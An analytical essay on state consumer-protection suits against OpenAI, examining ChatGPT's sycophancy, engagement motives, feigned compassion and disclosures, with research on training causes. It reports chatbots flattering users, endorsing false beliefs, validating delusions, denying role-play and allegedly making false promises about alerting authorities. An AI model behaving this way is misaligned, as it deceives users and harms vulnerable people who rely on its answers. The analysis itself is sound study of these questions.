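ChatGPT's memory might also make it more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI built its memory feature deliberately, but the feature's obvious purpose is to save users from repeating themselves, so the extra agreement is more likely a side effect than a goal. OpenAI has known about this possibility since at least May 2025, when it wrote that memory sometimes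 made sycophancy worse.

### How much the states need to prove

None of this proves that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be overly agreeable, but the states don't need to prove that. For the period after the withdrawal, a known fault could support the omission claims in Arizona, Iowa and Kansas if those states can also prove why OpenAI stayed silent. In Idaho, where carelessness can be enough, the missing launch test and the testers' doubts could support the state's case even for the April update.

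Florida portrays ChatGPT as "deliberately designed to foster emotional dependence", in the Miami Herald's words. It also accuses OpenAI of ignoring warnings and releasing a product that it knew was harmful, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Florida could prove the second accusation with evidence that OpenAI knew of a fault, even if it never found a document showing that OpenAI wanted people to become dependent.

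The eight states argue that OpenAI "engineered" ChatGPT's agreeableness to win trust, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, which makes their case depend more on OpenAI's purpose. If the agreeableness was an accident, OpenAI can't have created it to win trust or to keep people on the platform, but it could still have noticed it and kept it for either reason.

### Whether the training method is to blame

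OpenAI can reply that sycophancy occurs in every company's chatbots. Sharma and colleagues found it in all five of the assistants they tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user asked "Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most resistant of the five to users who suggested a wrong answer. If competing companies all train on human preferences and all produce sycophantic models, their shared method is a better explanation than a plan at one company.

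OpenAI's use of a common training method weakens the claim that ChatGPT's behavior reveals the company's motive. It does little to rebut the claim that OpenAI was responsible for the behavior, because a company that uses this method still chooses its training signals and launch tests. In April 2025, OpenAI changed a few signals, which made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and reversed the change within days.

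Experiments also suggest that companies have some control over sycophancy. A company can train a chatbot by having an AI model, instead of human raters, grade its answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model this way, using criteria that either emphasized or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasizing these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The effect was small, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce it, but it shows how a company could aim for kindness and get some sycophancy as well.

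A company can also train against sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from an answer's reward whenever it endorses a user's false belief. They prove that, in their idealized model, the right penalty stops preference training from making the chatbot more sycophantic while changing the rest of its behavior as little as possible. In practice, the company would need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is often only implied, and the chatbot might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. OpenAI had choices, though it can fairly say that none was a simple fix. The more it stresses that the whole industry has this problem, the harder it will be to argue that it didn't see the problem coming.

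New York's June 2026 subpoena was part of a wider investigation by attorneys general from several states, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. The most useful document they could obtain on intent would be one in which someone at OpenAI compared two versions of ChatGPT, knew which was more agreeable, and explained why the company should release that one.

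## Whether the aim was to keep people on the platform

The states claim that sycophancy makes people use ChatGPT more and that OpenAI chose sycophancy for that reason. Experiments suggest that people want to return to a chatbot that agrees with them, but don't show that sycophancy makes anyone stay longer. The best public evidence of OpenAI's reasons is a New York Times report that the company released its April 2025 update after tests showed users coming back. This suggests that OpenAI wanted the return visits, but doesn't show that anyone there wanted ChatGPT to flatter users.

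### From the product to the motive

The states infer, at least partly from ChatGPT's behavior, that OpenAI was trying to "juice engagement, and build dependency", as Bernard and Hendrix put it.

Engagement is different from dependency. A programmer who opens ChatGPT forty times a day to fix his code is highly engaged, but he might switch to a better tool tomorrow. Someone who can't sleep without talking to ChatGPT is dependent on it, even if she only talks for ten minutes. Other plaintiffs allege addiction, a stronger term. In Allan Brooks's complaint, Tech Justice Law (2025) alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be "addictive", and Texas alleges in a separate suit that it is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The eight states could prove that OpenAI pursued engagement without proving that anyone became addicted.

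Sycophancy could bring people back without anyone at OpenAI having planned it, and OpenAI could have kept ChatGPT agreeable in the mistaken belief that this would bring people back. OpenAI's own tests are better evidence of its motive than any academic experiment, because motive depends on what people at the company believed.

### Whether agreement brings people back

Cheng and colleagues found that eleven models affirmed users' actions more often than people did. They also compared a sycophantic AI with one that wasn't, in two experiments with about 1,600 participants altogether. In one experiment, participants imagined themselves in a written conflict and read the AI's response. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their lives in a live chat. Both times, the people who got the sycophantic AI trusted it more, rated its answers more highly and said they were more likely to use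 it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict.

This is good evidence that sycophancy makes a chatbot more appealing, because the researchers varied the sycophancy themselves. But they asked people whether they would return, rather than observing whether they did. They also didn't test whether sycophancy makes people talk for longer, and someone who gets quick agreement might leave sooner than someone who has to argue.

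The experiments also weaken OpenAI's argument that return visits are a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the AI that left them less willing to make peace, and its answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. People can evidently want to come back to advice that serves them badly. The researchers conclude that anyone can be susceptible, not only vulnerable people, which helps states whose laws protect ordinary customers.

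In a four-week trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI recorded how long 981 people used ChatGPT (Fang et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and varied whether they talked about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. The voice versions at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank at high levels of use.

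The Florida Attorney General's Office cites a different result from this trial. People who spent more time on ChatGPT each day were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But Fang and colleagues didn't assign anyone to spend more time on it, so ChatGPT may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. They also didn't compare a sycophantic ChatGPT with a franker one, so the trial can't show that sycophancy causes heavy use.

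Florida also cites a 2026 study from Drexel University, in which Namvarpour and colleagues analyzed teenagers' Reddit posts about relying too much on chatbots. Many of the teenagers had started using chatbots for entertainment or emotional support. The researchers found all six of the usual components of behavioral addiction in the posts, including withdrawal and relapse, and some of the teenagers described lost sleep and trouble at school. The posts show that some teenagers feel hooked, but not how common this is, because teenagers without a problem have little reason to write about one. The study's title refers to "AI Companion Chatbots", which people use more for company than for help with tasks, but Florida's lawyers describe the study as research on chatbots "like ChatGPT".

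Too much flattery can also put people off. Rehani and colleagues found that people tended to like an excited chatbot but not an obsequious one, and users complained publicly about the April 2025 update within days. A company that cared only about engagement would therefore want a chatbot that agrees with people without sounding servile, so removing the most embarrassing flattery would have been consistent with the motive the states allege.

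The most useful experiment would give one large group of users a more sycophantic ChatGPT than another for several weeks, and compare how often and how long each group uses it. OpenAI is best placed to run this experiment and has already run something similar.

### What OpenAI measured

Before OpenAI released the April 2025 update, it ran an A/B test, in which a company gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares how they behave. In its longer account of the update, OpenAI listed usage patterns among the things such tests measure.

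The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, which the Times described as too ready to validate users and "too eager to keep the conversation going." Managers overruled the team when the A/B test showed that people kept coming back, according to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

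This is the strongest public evidence of the alleged motive. It comes from inside the company and concerns an actual decision, in which managers had favorable figures on users returning and released the update despite a warning about the model's manner. But the update changed several things at once, so OpenAI couldn't tell from the overall figures whether the model's agreeableness brought people back. The managers may have thought they were releasing a more useful model that a few colleagues found irritating.

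Hill and Valentino-DeVries compare OpenAI to a company that turns a dial and "inadvertently" destabilizes some of its users. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes their investigation as showing that OpenAI optimized ChatGPT to increase interaction and "unintentionally" made mental health crises worse. The Times found nearly 50 people who had such crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. A state could accept that OpenAI didn't intend these harms and still argue that it was pursuing engagement.

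The Times also reported that in October 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told employees that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Turley thought the safer model was making that goal harder to reach, but this doesn't prove that OpenAI made ChatGPT more sycophantic in response. The states would need to find out what the company changed over the following months and why.

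Altman denied the motive that same month, writing on X that ChatGPT should be able to act like a friend for people who wanted that, but that the purpose was not to maximize usage. He also promised a version closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers within days after they protested. Some of OpenAI's most loyal customers clearly valued the old model's personality, but they may have valued its warmth or writing style more than its willingness to agree, so their protest doesn't show that OpenAI was selling sycophancy.

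The internal material in the complaints is less useful on this point because much of it is about safety testing. Florida also quotes executives discussing profit in 2017, five years before ChatGPT existed, including the line "maybe we should just flip to a for-profit". This is evidence that the executives were interested in money, but it is not about how a chatbot should talk to people.

### How engagement turns into money

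A commercial motive is plausible only if engagement pays, and how it pays affects what kind of engagement OpenAI would want.

Subscriptions are the most direct way for OpenAI to make money from heavy use. ChatGPT's free version is limited and paying customers get more computing power, so a heavy user has a reason to upgrade, as Brooks did. OpenAI gives a more favorable account of this process in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), where it suggests that people whom ChatGPT really helps will want it to do more for them and will subscribe. But once someone pays a flat monthly fee, extra hours of use add computing costs without adding revenue, so OpenAI profits more from keeping subscribers for years than from increasing the time they spend on ChatGPT.

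Advertising rewards time on the platform more directly, because each additional message is another chance to show an ad. But OpenAI didn't start testing ads in ChatGPT until early 2026, so ad revenue can't have been an immediate reward for releasing the April 2025 update, though the company may already have been thinking about it. Ad revenue is a more plausible motive for choices OpenAI has made since.

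Florida emphasizes data, alleging that ChatGPT's default settings let OpenAI train on people's conversations and that the memory feature, also on by default, draws people further in by reflecting their own details back to them. A warm, agreeable chatbot probably does get people to reveal more, but how much that helps OpenAI is less clear. The company has an enormous number of conversations to learn from, and Brooks's three weeks of conversations about false mathematics would be poor material for training a model to be accurate.

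OpenAI also depends on investors. Florida puts OpenAI's valuation at about $17 billion when ChatGPT launched and more than $850 billion less than four years later. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company is under enormous pressure to justify its valuation and needs billions from investors for staff, chips and data centers. A growing number of daily users helps OpenAI make its case to investors, but each person counts once a day no matter how long they stay.

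Most of these incentives reward frequent visits more than long ones, which fits poorly with Arizona's allegation that OpenAI wanted to keep young users engaged "for as long as possible". Almost any business also has an incentive to bring customers back. To distinguish OpenAI, the states would need proof that it knowingly accepted worse answers in return for more visits. The reported decision to overrule the tone team is close to such proof, but the states would have to show that the managers understood the warning to be about the quality of the answers.

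### OpenAI's denial and its figures

In August 2025, more than a year before the eight states sued, OpenAI wrote, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention," and said it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. It added in the same post that it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) took this to mean that OpenAI measures success by return visits instead of session length.

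The denial is therefore narrow, because OpenAI played down how long people stay but acknowledged tracking how often they return. If the states allege only that it wanted longer sessions, its answer may be true and sufficient. They would do better to allege that it wanted people to keep returning, and then ask what it was willing to do to bring them back.

OpenAI introduced break reminders for long sessions on the day of that post. They suggest that OpenAI did not want every session to last as long as possible, at least from then on. They came too late for Brooks, whose three weeks were in May. They are also weak evidence that OpenAI didn't care about engagement, because streaming services and social networks use similar reminders, as 9to5Mac notes. The states could ask OpenAI whether the reminders shorten sessions, which it should be able to measure.

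In October 2026, OpenAI said that teenagers spent an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. This is good evidence that most teenagers don't spend their days talking to it, but a few still could. If 990 out of 1,000 teenagers spent ten minutes a day on it and the other ten spent eight hours, the average would be 14.7 minutes.

An average limits how many heavy users there can be. If everyone else spent no time on ChatGPT, an average of 15 minutes would allow at most the following shares of heavy users.

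| Time on ChatGPT each day | Largest possible share of teenagers |
| --- | --- |
| 1 hour or more | 25% |
| 2 hours or more | 12.5% |
| 4 hours or more | 6.3% |
| 8 hours or more | 3.1% |

The real shares must be smaller, since other teenagers also use ChatGPT. OpenAI can fairly say that very heavy use is rare, but even 1% of millions of teenagers is tens of thousands of people, and the most serious allegations are about such heavy users. Brooks, an adult whom the figures don't cover, averaged more than 14 hours a day.

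Laura Zimmerman, who directs research on young people and AI at the advocacy group Common Sense Media, raised other objections in AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). She questioned whether OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers. If a 14-year-old has given a false age and OpenAI's age-estimation system hasn't caught it, his hours count as an adult's. Zimmerman also said that ChatGPT can do a student's homework in seconds, so 15 minutes can matter a great deal. That is a reasonable point about harm, but it doesn't support the claim that OpenAI wanted to keep teenagers on the platform. If anything, a student whose homework is done that quickly can leave sooner. Her organization has also taken a side, since it wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it can make a safe product for teenagers.

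OpenAI's other figure, that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for purposes such as learning and productivity, is weak for a different reason. It could include a girl who asks ChatGPT about algebra in the afternoon and confides in it at midnight. Florida cites a Common Sense Media survey, which found that one in three teenagers use AI chatbots for social interaction and relationships. The survey wasn't limited to ChatGPT, but both figures could be accurate because the same teenager can use a chatbot for both purposes.

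OpenAI could answer the states more convincingly by publishing the share of adults and of teenagers who spend more than, say, two hours a day on ChatGPT. It could also show how those shares changed when it replaced one model with another. If very heavy use fell after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, the states would have some evidence that GPT-4o's manner kept people on the platform, though GPT-5 differed in other ways too. If heavy use didn't fall, OpenAI would have a much better reply than an average.

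### Whether the states have to prove a motive

None of the eight states has to prove that OpenAI wanted more engagement, because their consumer protection acts don't make motive an element of the violation. A company that misleads customers about its chatbot can break the law whether it did so for money, out of pride or through carelessness.

Motive can still help a state prove the mental states that some of the acts require. Arizona, for example, has to show in an omission claim that OpenAI intended people to rely on its silence. Suppose Mayes obtained a memo in which a manager advised against warning users about sycophancy because fewer of them would come back. A court could infer from that motive that OpenAI wanted people to keep trusting ChatGPT's answers. In Kansas, the same memo would help Kobach prove that the omission was willful.

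A memo that discussed only return visits would help much less. It would show that OpenAI wanted customers, which nobody disputes, but not that it wanted to keep them ignorant. The Times's account of the April decision has the same limitation because it covers why OpenAI released a model, not what it chose to tell people about it.

Motive matters less for an unfairness claim, which depends on the harm to consumers. OpenAI could lose such a claim even if its intentions were good, and wanting more engagement would not by itself make it liable.

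The states have nevertheless made motive a prominent part of their account, perhaps because it makes the rest easier to believe. A jury may struggle to see why a company would want its product to agree with people who are wrong, and money is a simple explanation. If OpenAI's records show that it never linked agreeableness to return visits, the states would lose that explanation, but they could still prove that ChatGPT was sycophantic and that OpenAI knew it.

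## Whether simulated compassion can be a false statement

The states also allege that ChatGPT feigns compassion. None of the disputed OpenAI statements that Kampmark lists is a promise that ChatGPT cares about anyone, so any falsehood must be in how the chatbot talks. That will be hard to prove when the user is an adult who knows that ChatGPT is software. The states have a better case when the user is a child, or when a warm reply also includes a claim about what ChatGPT will do.

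### The features the states object to

Arizona uses the phrase at least twice, first about all users and then about children. It alleges that children are hooked on ChatGPT and that the show of compassion is a way of gathering their data.

Bernard and Hendrix describe the mimicry of emotion as part of the states' evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users. A state can use the mimicry only as evidence without showing that it could fool anyone, but a state that calls the mimicry itself deceptive has to identify a false impression it is likely to create.

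Anthropomorphic design covers several features, which could create different impressions.

| Feature | Example | What a user might conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-person emotional language | "I'm so sorry you're going through this" | It feels something about my situation |
| Memory of personal details | It asks how last week's job interview went | It has been thinking about me |
| Mirroring of mood | Its replies turn somber when the user is sad | It shares my feelings |
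| Voice | A laugh, or a softer tone | There is someone on the line |
| Offers of friendship | It calls itself a friend and promises to be there | We have a relationship, and it will keep its side |

The Florida Attorney General's Office objects to most of these. It alleges that memory let ChatGPT simulate a "personal" connection, and that the chatbot keeps using language that implies people are talking to a "you" and never an "it".

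Private plaintiffs make similar allegations about particular phrases. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of a man who nearly died, alleges that OpenAI engineered GPT-4o to promise vulnerable users that it would be "here with you". Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI intentionally designed GPT-4o to "imitate human affectations". GPT-4o titled a woman's chats about attempting suicide "Trying Again Together", and she later killed herself.

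OpenAI has been fairly open about choosing a warm manner for ChatGPT. Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behavior, wrote in a June 2025 essay, *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be warm and thoughtful without seeking emotional bonds with users. She added that the company wouldn't give it an invented life story, romantic interests or a fear of death. The states can quote the essay to show that the warmth was deliberate, while OpenAI can use it to show that it drew a line between a pleasant manner and pretending to have an inner life.

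### The argument and its premises

The states' one-word accusation, "feign", leaves most of the reasoning unstated. It could run as follows.

1. An expression of care implies that someone cares.
2. When ChatGPT expresses care, no one does, or at least OpenAI doesn't know that anyone does.
3. Users rely on the implication, for example by confiding in ChatGPT or giving its advice more weight.
4. So the expression misleads them.

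In their December 2025 letter, the Iowa Attorney General and her colleagues avoided this reasoning by defining all "anthropomorphic outputs" as delusional output, whether or not anyone believed them. A court applying a consumer statute would consider what a customer is likely to believe.

### When words of care make a claim

The first premise is not true of every kind word. A company that prints "Thinking of you" on its cards hasn't lied, because the message comes from whoever signs the card. No one else signs ChatGPT's messages. OpenAI could still argue that people take comfort from the words, as they might from an unsigned card, without imagining anyone behind them. But unlike a card, ChatGPT replies, which makes it easier to imagine that someone is there.

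Much of ChatGPT's sympathy is like a call-center script. When a bored agent reads out, "I completely understand how frustrating this is," the caller takes it as good manners, and it would be odd for a state to sue over it. But suppose the script continues, "I had the same trouble at home, and our premium plan fixed it." If the agent had no such trouble, the company has told the caller something false to sell a plan.

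Some of the replies that Florida cites go beyond good manners in this way. When 16-year-old Adam Raine told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts, it offered their conversation as "the first place where someone actually sees you". The word "someone" comes close to a claim that a person, or something like one, was paying attention. Florida also alleges that ChatGPT told another user, Joshua Enneking, that it would alert the authorities if he described specific, imminent plans for suicide, and then did not alert them.

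The alleged promise to Enneking is the easiest of these to test, because it concerns what the product does. A court could check the promise against what OpenAI's systems do, without a theory of machine feelings. But the promise comes from one man's conversations, so to support the broader allegation about design, a state would have to show that ChatGPT regularly made such promises.

A novel's narrator can say "I loved her" without deceiving anyone, since readers know that the author made the narrator up. Someone who asks ChatGPT to play a devoted friend is in much the same position as those readers, but ChatGPT can deny that it is playing. When Allan Brooks asked whether his mathematical discoveries were only a game, it answered, "No, I'm not role-playing." That denial was about mathematics, but if someone asked whether ChatGPT's friendship was real, a similar answer would be hard to defend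 as fiction.

### Whether anyone cares

Most people would say that ChatGPT feels nothing, though some philosophers and AI researchers consider the question open. The states probably don't need to settle it. OpenAI would be unlikely to want to defend itself by arguing that ChatGPT does care about its users, because that would raise questions about how OpenAI treats ChatGPT. Iowa and Kansas require sellers to have a reasonable basis for certain claims about their products, so those states could also argue that OpenAI had no basis for suggesting that ChatGPT cares.

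In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to pretend to be human or to have feelings, though they may respond naturally to pleasantries. The rule helps OpenAI argue that it did not intend to deceive, because a company that planned to feign compassion would be unlikely to publish a rule against it. The rule also shows that OpenAI saw the danger. If OpenAI's tests showed that ChatGPT regularly broke the rule, the states would have evidence that the company knew about the fault.

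"Care" can refer to conduct as well as feeling. A nurse at the end of a long shift may feel little and still care for her patient well, by reading the chart and noticing that the dose is wrong. In this sense, "I care about you" means roughly "I am looking out for your interests", and whether that is true depends on what ChatGPT does. Lines's lawyers make this kind of allegation when they write that GPT-4o mimicked empathy "without any of the human judgment needed to recognize a life in crisis".

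The states would benefit from adopting this meaning. They wouldn't have to argue about consciousness, and they could connect feigned compassion to sycophancy, since a sycophantic chatbot doesn't act in its users' interests. OpenAI would also have a fair chance to respond with evidence. If ChatGPT usually urges distressed users to get help, its expressions of concern are mostly accurate under this meaning.

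### Warmth and accuracy

In 2025, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether making a chatbot warmer makes it less reliable. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on conversations in which they had rewritten the replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They compared each warm model with its original on factual questions, conspiracy theories and medical advice.

Models trained to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. They were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Training models to sound colder didn't cause a similar loss of accuracy, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the result. The problem barely showed up on standard tests of ability, so a company could miss it.

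These results suggest that warmth can mislead users who take it as a sign that ChatGPT is looking out for them, especially when they are unhappy. But the researchers added the warmth themselves, so the experiment can't show that OpenAI's own version of GPT-4o was less accurate because it was warm.

### What users believe about chatbots' feelings

Surveys suggest that many people don't rule out ChatGPT having an inner life, which may not help OpenAI's defense. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), Colombatto and Fleming asked 300 Americans how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. Two-thirds chose a point above the lowest on the scale, which means they gave it at least some capacity for experience, but not necessarily that they thought it was conscious. People who used ChatGPT more often gave it higher ratings.

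*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat et al., 2025) reports a 2023 survey in which one in five American adults believed that some AI system was already sentient. A fifth of consumers could well be the "significant minority" that the FTC's test for deception requires. But someone can believe an AI is sentient without believing it cares about them. For a consumer case, a better survey question would be what ChatGPT's users think "I'm here for you" means.

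Florida's evidence on this point is thin. The state relies on a 2025 experiment in which people chatted with both a person and GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, and judged the model to be the human more often than they chose the actual person. The researchers had instructed the model to play a particular kind of person, and participants didn't know which partner was which, whereas ChatGPT's customers know they are talking to a model. Florida also quotes the Stanford psychiatrist Nina Vasan on chatbots that say "I dream about you", but it doesn't attribute the line to ChatGPT, and the article it cites is about AI companions.

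Florida also carelessly alleges that about half of "users" have used AI for psychological support in the past year. The survey it cites covered people with ongoing mental health conditions who already used chatbots, so the figure is weak evidence about ChatGPT's customers in general. It may still matter for a claim about vulnerable people.

Telling people that an AI wrote what they are reading changes how they take it. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) showed more than 6,000 people sympathetic replies to their own emotional experiences. An AI had written all of the replies, but participants who were told that a person had written them found them more empathic and supportive. Most of the difference came from replies that expressed shared feeling or concern.

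This is good evidence for the first premise, because people seem to hear words of care as more than pleasant phrasing and value them more when they think a person means them. It also helps OpenAI, because if people discount an AI's sympathy once they know its source, ChatGPT's users may already do so. The experiments don't show whether this discounting lasts through weeks of conversation. Brooks believed what ChatGPT told him even though he knew all along that he was using it.

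### The objection that everyone knows it is software

OpenAI's obvious defense is that nobody signs up for ChatGPT expecting a person to answer. The product's name combines "chat" with the name of a type of model, and news coverage of AI is hard to avoid. On this view, a reasonable adult takes "I'm so sorry" from ChatGPT much as he takes "Have a nice day" from a parking machine.

Florida anticipates the defense that users know ChatGPT is a machine. It argues that even users who know this may believe that the machine is "an actual aware artificial intelligence". Knowing that ChatGPT is an AI would correct the belief that a human cares, but not the belief that the AI does. If a chatbot opens with "I'm an AI" and says an hour later, "I care about you, and I always will," the two statements don't contradict each other, so the first won't necessarily stop a user from believing the second.

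Consumer law also looks at the net impression, meaning what a customer takes away from the whole encounter. An accurate notice at the start of a conversation might count for little against hundreds of affectionate messages, though its effect would depend on the user. Someone who opens ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet and gets a friendly sentence or two comes away with the impression of a polite tool, while someone who talks to it every night about a divorce could come to see it as a confidant.

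The defense is weakest for children. If a chatbot tells a nine-year-old that it missed her, she may not know that a program can produce that sentence without missing anyone. If OpenAI aimed ChatGPT at teenagers, what adults know wouldn't matter under the FTC's test. But 16-year-olds differ from nine-year-olds, and many teenagers understand chatbots better than their parents do, so the states would need evidence about the specific ages they have in mind.

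Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies centers on children and alleges that the company's chatbots were "intentionally modeled to simulate friendship, empathy, and trust", according to Bloomberg Government. That allegation fits ChatGPT less well, because OpenAI sells it mostly as an assistant.

KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Nebraska is also suing under its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, a law on how online services treat children. If part of Nebraska's objection is to what ChatGPT's design does to young users, the state may not have to prove for that claim that any of them held a false belief.

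### What the AI disclosure laws imply

Several legislatures have decided that a chatbot's humanlike manner can mislead people. The following three laws show what lawmakers considered deceptive, though none of them governs the eight lawsuits.

| Law | When a company must give notice | What the notice must convey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maine's 2025 chatbot law | When a chatbot used in commerce may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human | The consumer isn't dealing with a human |
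| New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025 | At the start of an interaction and at least every three hours during a long one | The user isn't communicating with a human |
| California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026 | When a companion chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human; for known minors, always, with reminders at least every three hours | The chatbot is AI; reminders to minors also suggest a break |

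Maine's law is the most useful to the states because it treats a violation as a breach of Maine's general unfair trade practices act. Its legislature evidently saw imitating a human as an ordinary consumer matter. The three-hour reminders in New York and California suggest that lawmakers there thought people could forget what they learned at the start, but their judgment doesn't prove that reminders work.

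All three notices are about what the chatbot is, and none has to state that it has no feelings or isn't looking out for the user. A company could comply with every one of them and still sell a chatbot that tells lonely people it loves them. The laws support the idea that a human manner can deceive, but they mostly address the mistake of believing the chatbot is a person, which few ChatGPT users make.

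OpenAI can argue that legislators who wrote these laws specifically for chatbots required a notice and didn't ban warmth, so a judge might hesitate to find a broader ban in a statute from the 1970s. It could add that the European Union's AI Act excuses companies from giving notice when a reasonably well-informed person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. The states can reply that a new duty to disclose one fact doesn't give companies permission to mislead people about others. They can cite California's law, whose duties and remedies are cumulative with those in other laws.

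Some lawmakers have wanted to go further. *Too Much Chatter* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025) quotes a bill on children's use of companion chatbots whose findings blame teenagers' suicides on companies that "intentionally simulate social attachment and emotional intimacy". The bill's sponsors objected to the simulation itself, so a notice that the chatbot is an AI wouldn't have satisfied them. The eight states share that objection but are suing under older laws, so the states that rely on deception still have to show what false thing a user came to believe.

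## Whether OpenAI concealed it, and whether consumers would have cared

OpenAI has written publicly about sycophancy since at least February 2025, so the states will struggle to show that it concealed the subject. They have a better chance of showing that its disclosures didn't reach customers, since someone who opened the ChatGPT app was unlikely to come across them and much more likely to see general assurances about safety and usefulness. It is harder to judge whether a warning would have mattered to customers, because when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model best known for flattery, some users demanded it back.

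### What OpenAI told people, and what it knew

Florida makes the broadest accusation. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of "concealing serious risks" and "suppressing internal safety warnings" while it marketed ChatGPT aggressively. According to Opsahl, Bird accuses OpenAI in Iowa's petition of failing to provide proper warnings.

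The table compares OpenAI's statements with what it allegedly knew at the time. Most of the marketing and many of the allegations come from the Florida Attorney General's complaint. Some of the entries about what OpenAI knew come from its own accounts.

| Date | What OpenAI told consumers | What it published about sycophancy and related risks | What it knew, by allegation or admission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
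| 2022–2023 | | GPT-4 may give advice on committing crimes if a user's input is unsafe | Some GPT-4 features lacked the safety approval that Altman had told the board they had |
| 2024 | Memory makes ChatGPT "more helpful as you chat" | Users may come to rely on GPT-4o emotionally (safety report, August) | OpenAI gave GPT-4o one week of safety testing instead of months; a senior safety researcher told the board that safety came third |
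| February to 23 April 2025 | | The Model Spec tells models not to be sycophantic | Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" |
| 24–30 April 2025 | Altman announces better "intelligence and personality", then calls the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" | First account of the failed update | Expert testers had sensed a problem before the launch |
| May to August 2025 | GPT-5 is a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Longer account of the update; GPT-5 cuts sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6% on a test meant to provoke them | Its own measurements of GPT-4o, which it put back on sale in August |
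| October to December 2025 | A coming version will be closer to what people liked in GPT-4o | OpenAI "shares" the attorneys general's concerns | The head of ChatGPT had reportedly told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users |
| 2026 | ChatGPT is "[b]uilt with safety in mind" and "helps keep teens safe by default" | Announcement that GPT-4o will leave ChatGPT | The claims in Brooks's and other users' lawsuits |

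The allegations from 2022 to 2024 are serious, but if true, they show that OpenAI rushed its safety work, not that anyone there knew ChatGPT was telling people what they wanted to hear. Some of this was also public at the time. Jan Leike, the safety researcher in the 2024 row, posted his complaint about "shiny products" on X when he left that May. Altman replied that "we have a lot more to do", which the Tech Justice Law Project quotes as a hollow assurance.

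Most of the evidence that OpenAI knew about sycophancy comes from what OpenAI itself published, which is awkward for a claim that the company concealed it. On the warning about crimes, Florida already cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 as proof that the company has "known for years" about the danger, but anyone could read that report.

An attentive reader could infer from the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy that the models might be sycophantic. But the rule describes how ChatGPT is supposed to behave, so most readers would probably be reassured. If OpenAI knew that ChatGPT regularly broke the rule, the states could argue that publishing the rule without disclosing this was misleading. No test results from before April 2025 are public.

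OpenAI was more forthcoming about attachment. It published a safety report on GPT-4o in August 2024, three months after the model's release, in which it described a tester who told the model that this was their last day together. It also warned that a humanlike voice could strengthen such bonds. The report weakens any claim that OpenAI completely hid the risks of a humanlike manner, though few customers read safety reports.

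### OpenAI's best answer, and who heard it

OpenAI's public statements about the flattering update suggest that it wasn't hiding the fault. On 27 April 2025, three days after the company began releasing the update, Altman described the problem on X in plain language. Within about a week, OpenAI had withdrawn the update and given two explanations, and in August it published a measurement of how sycophantic the old model had been.

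This almost fully answers the concealment claim for the April update. Customers had that version for less than a week, and OpenAI described the fault within that week. Altman's post does give the states one possible argument, because he blamed the last couple of updates, not just the latest. If an earlier update was also at fault, withdrawing one of them may not have been enough.

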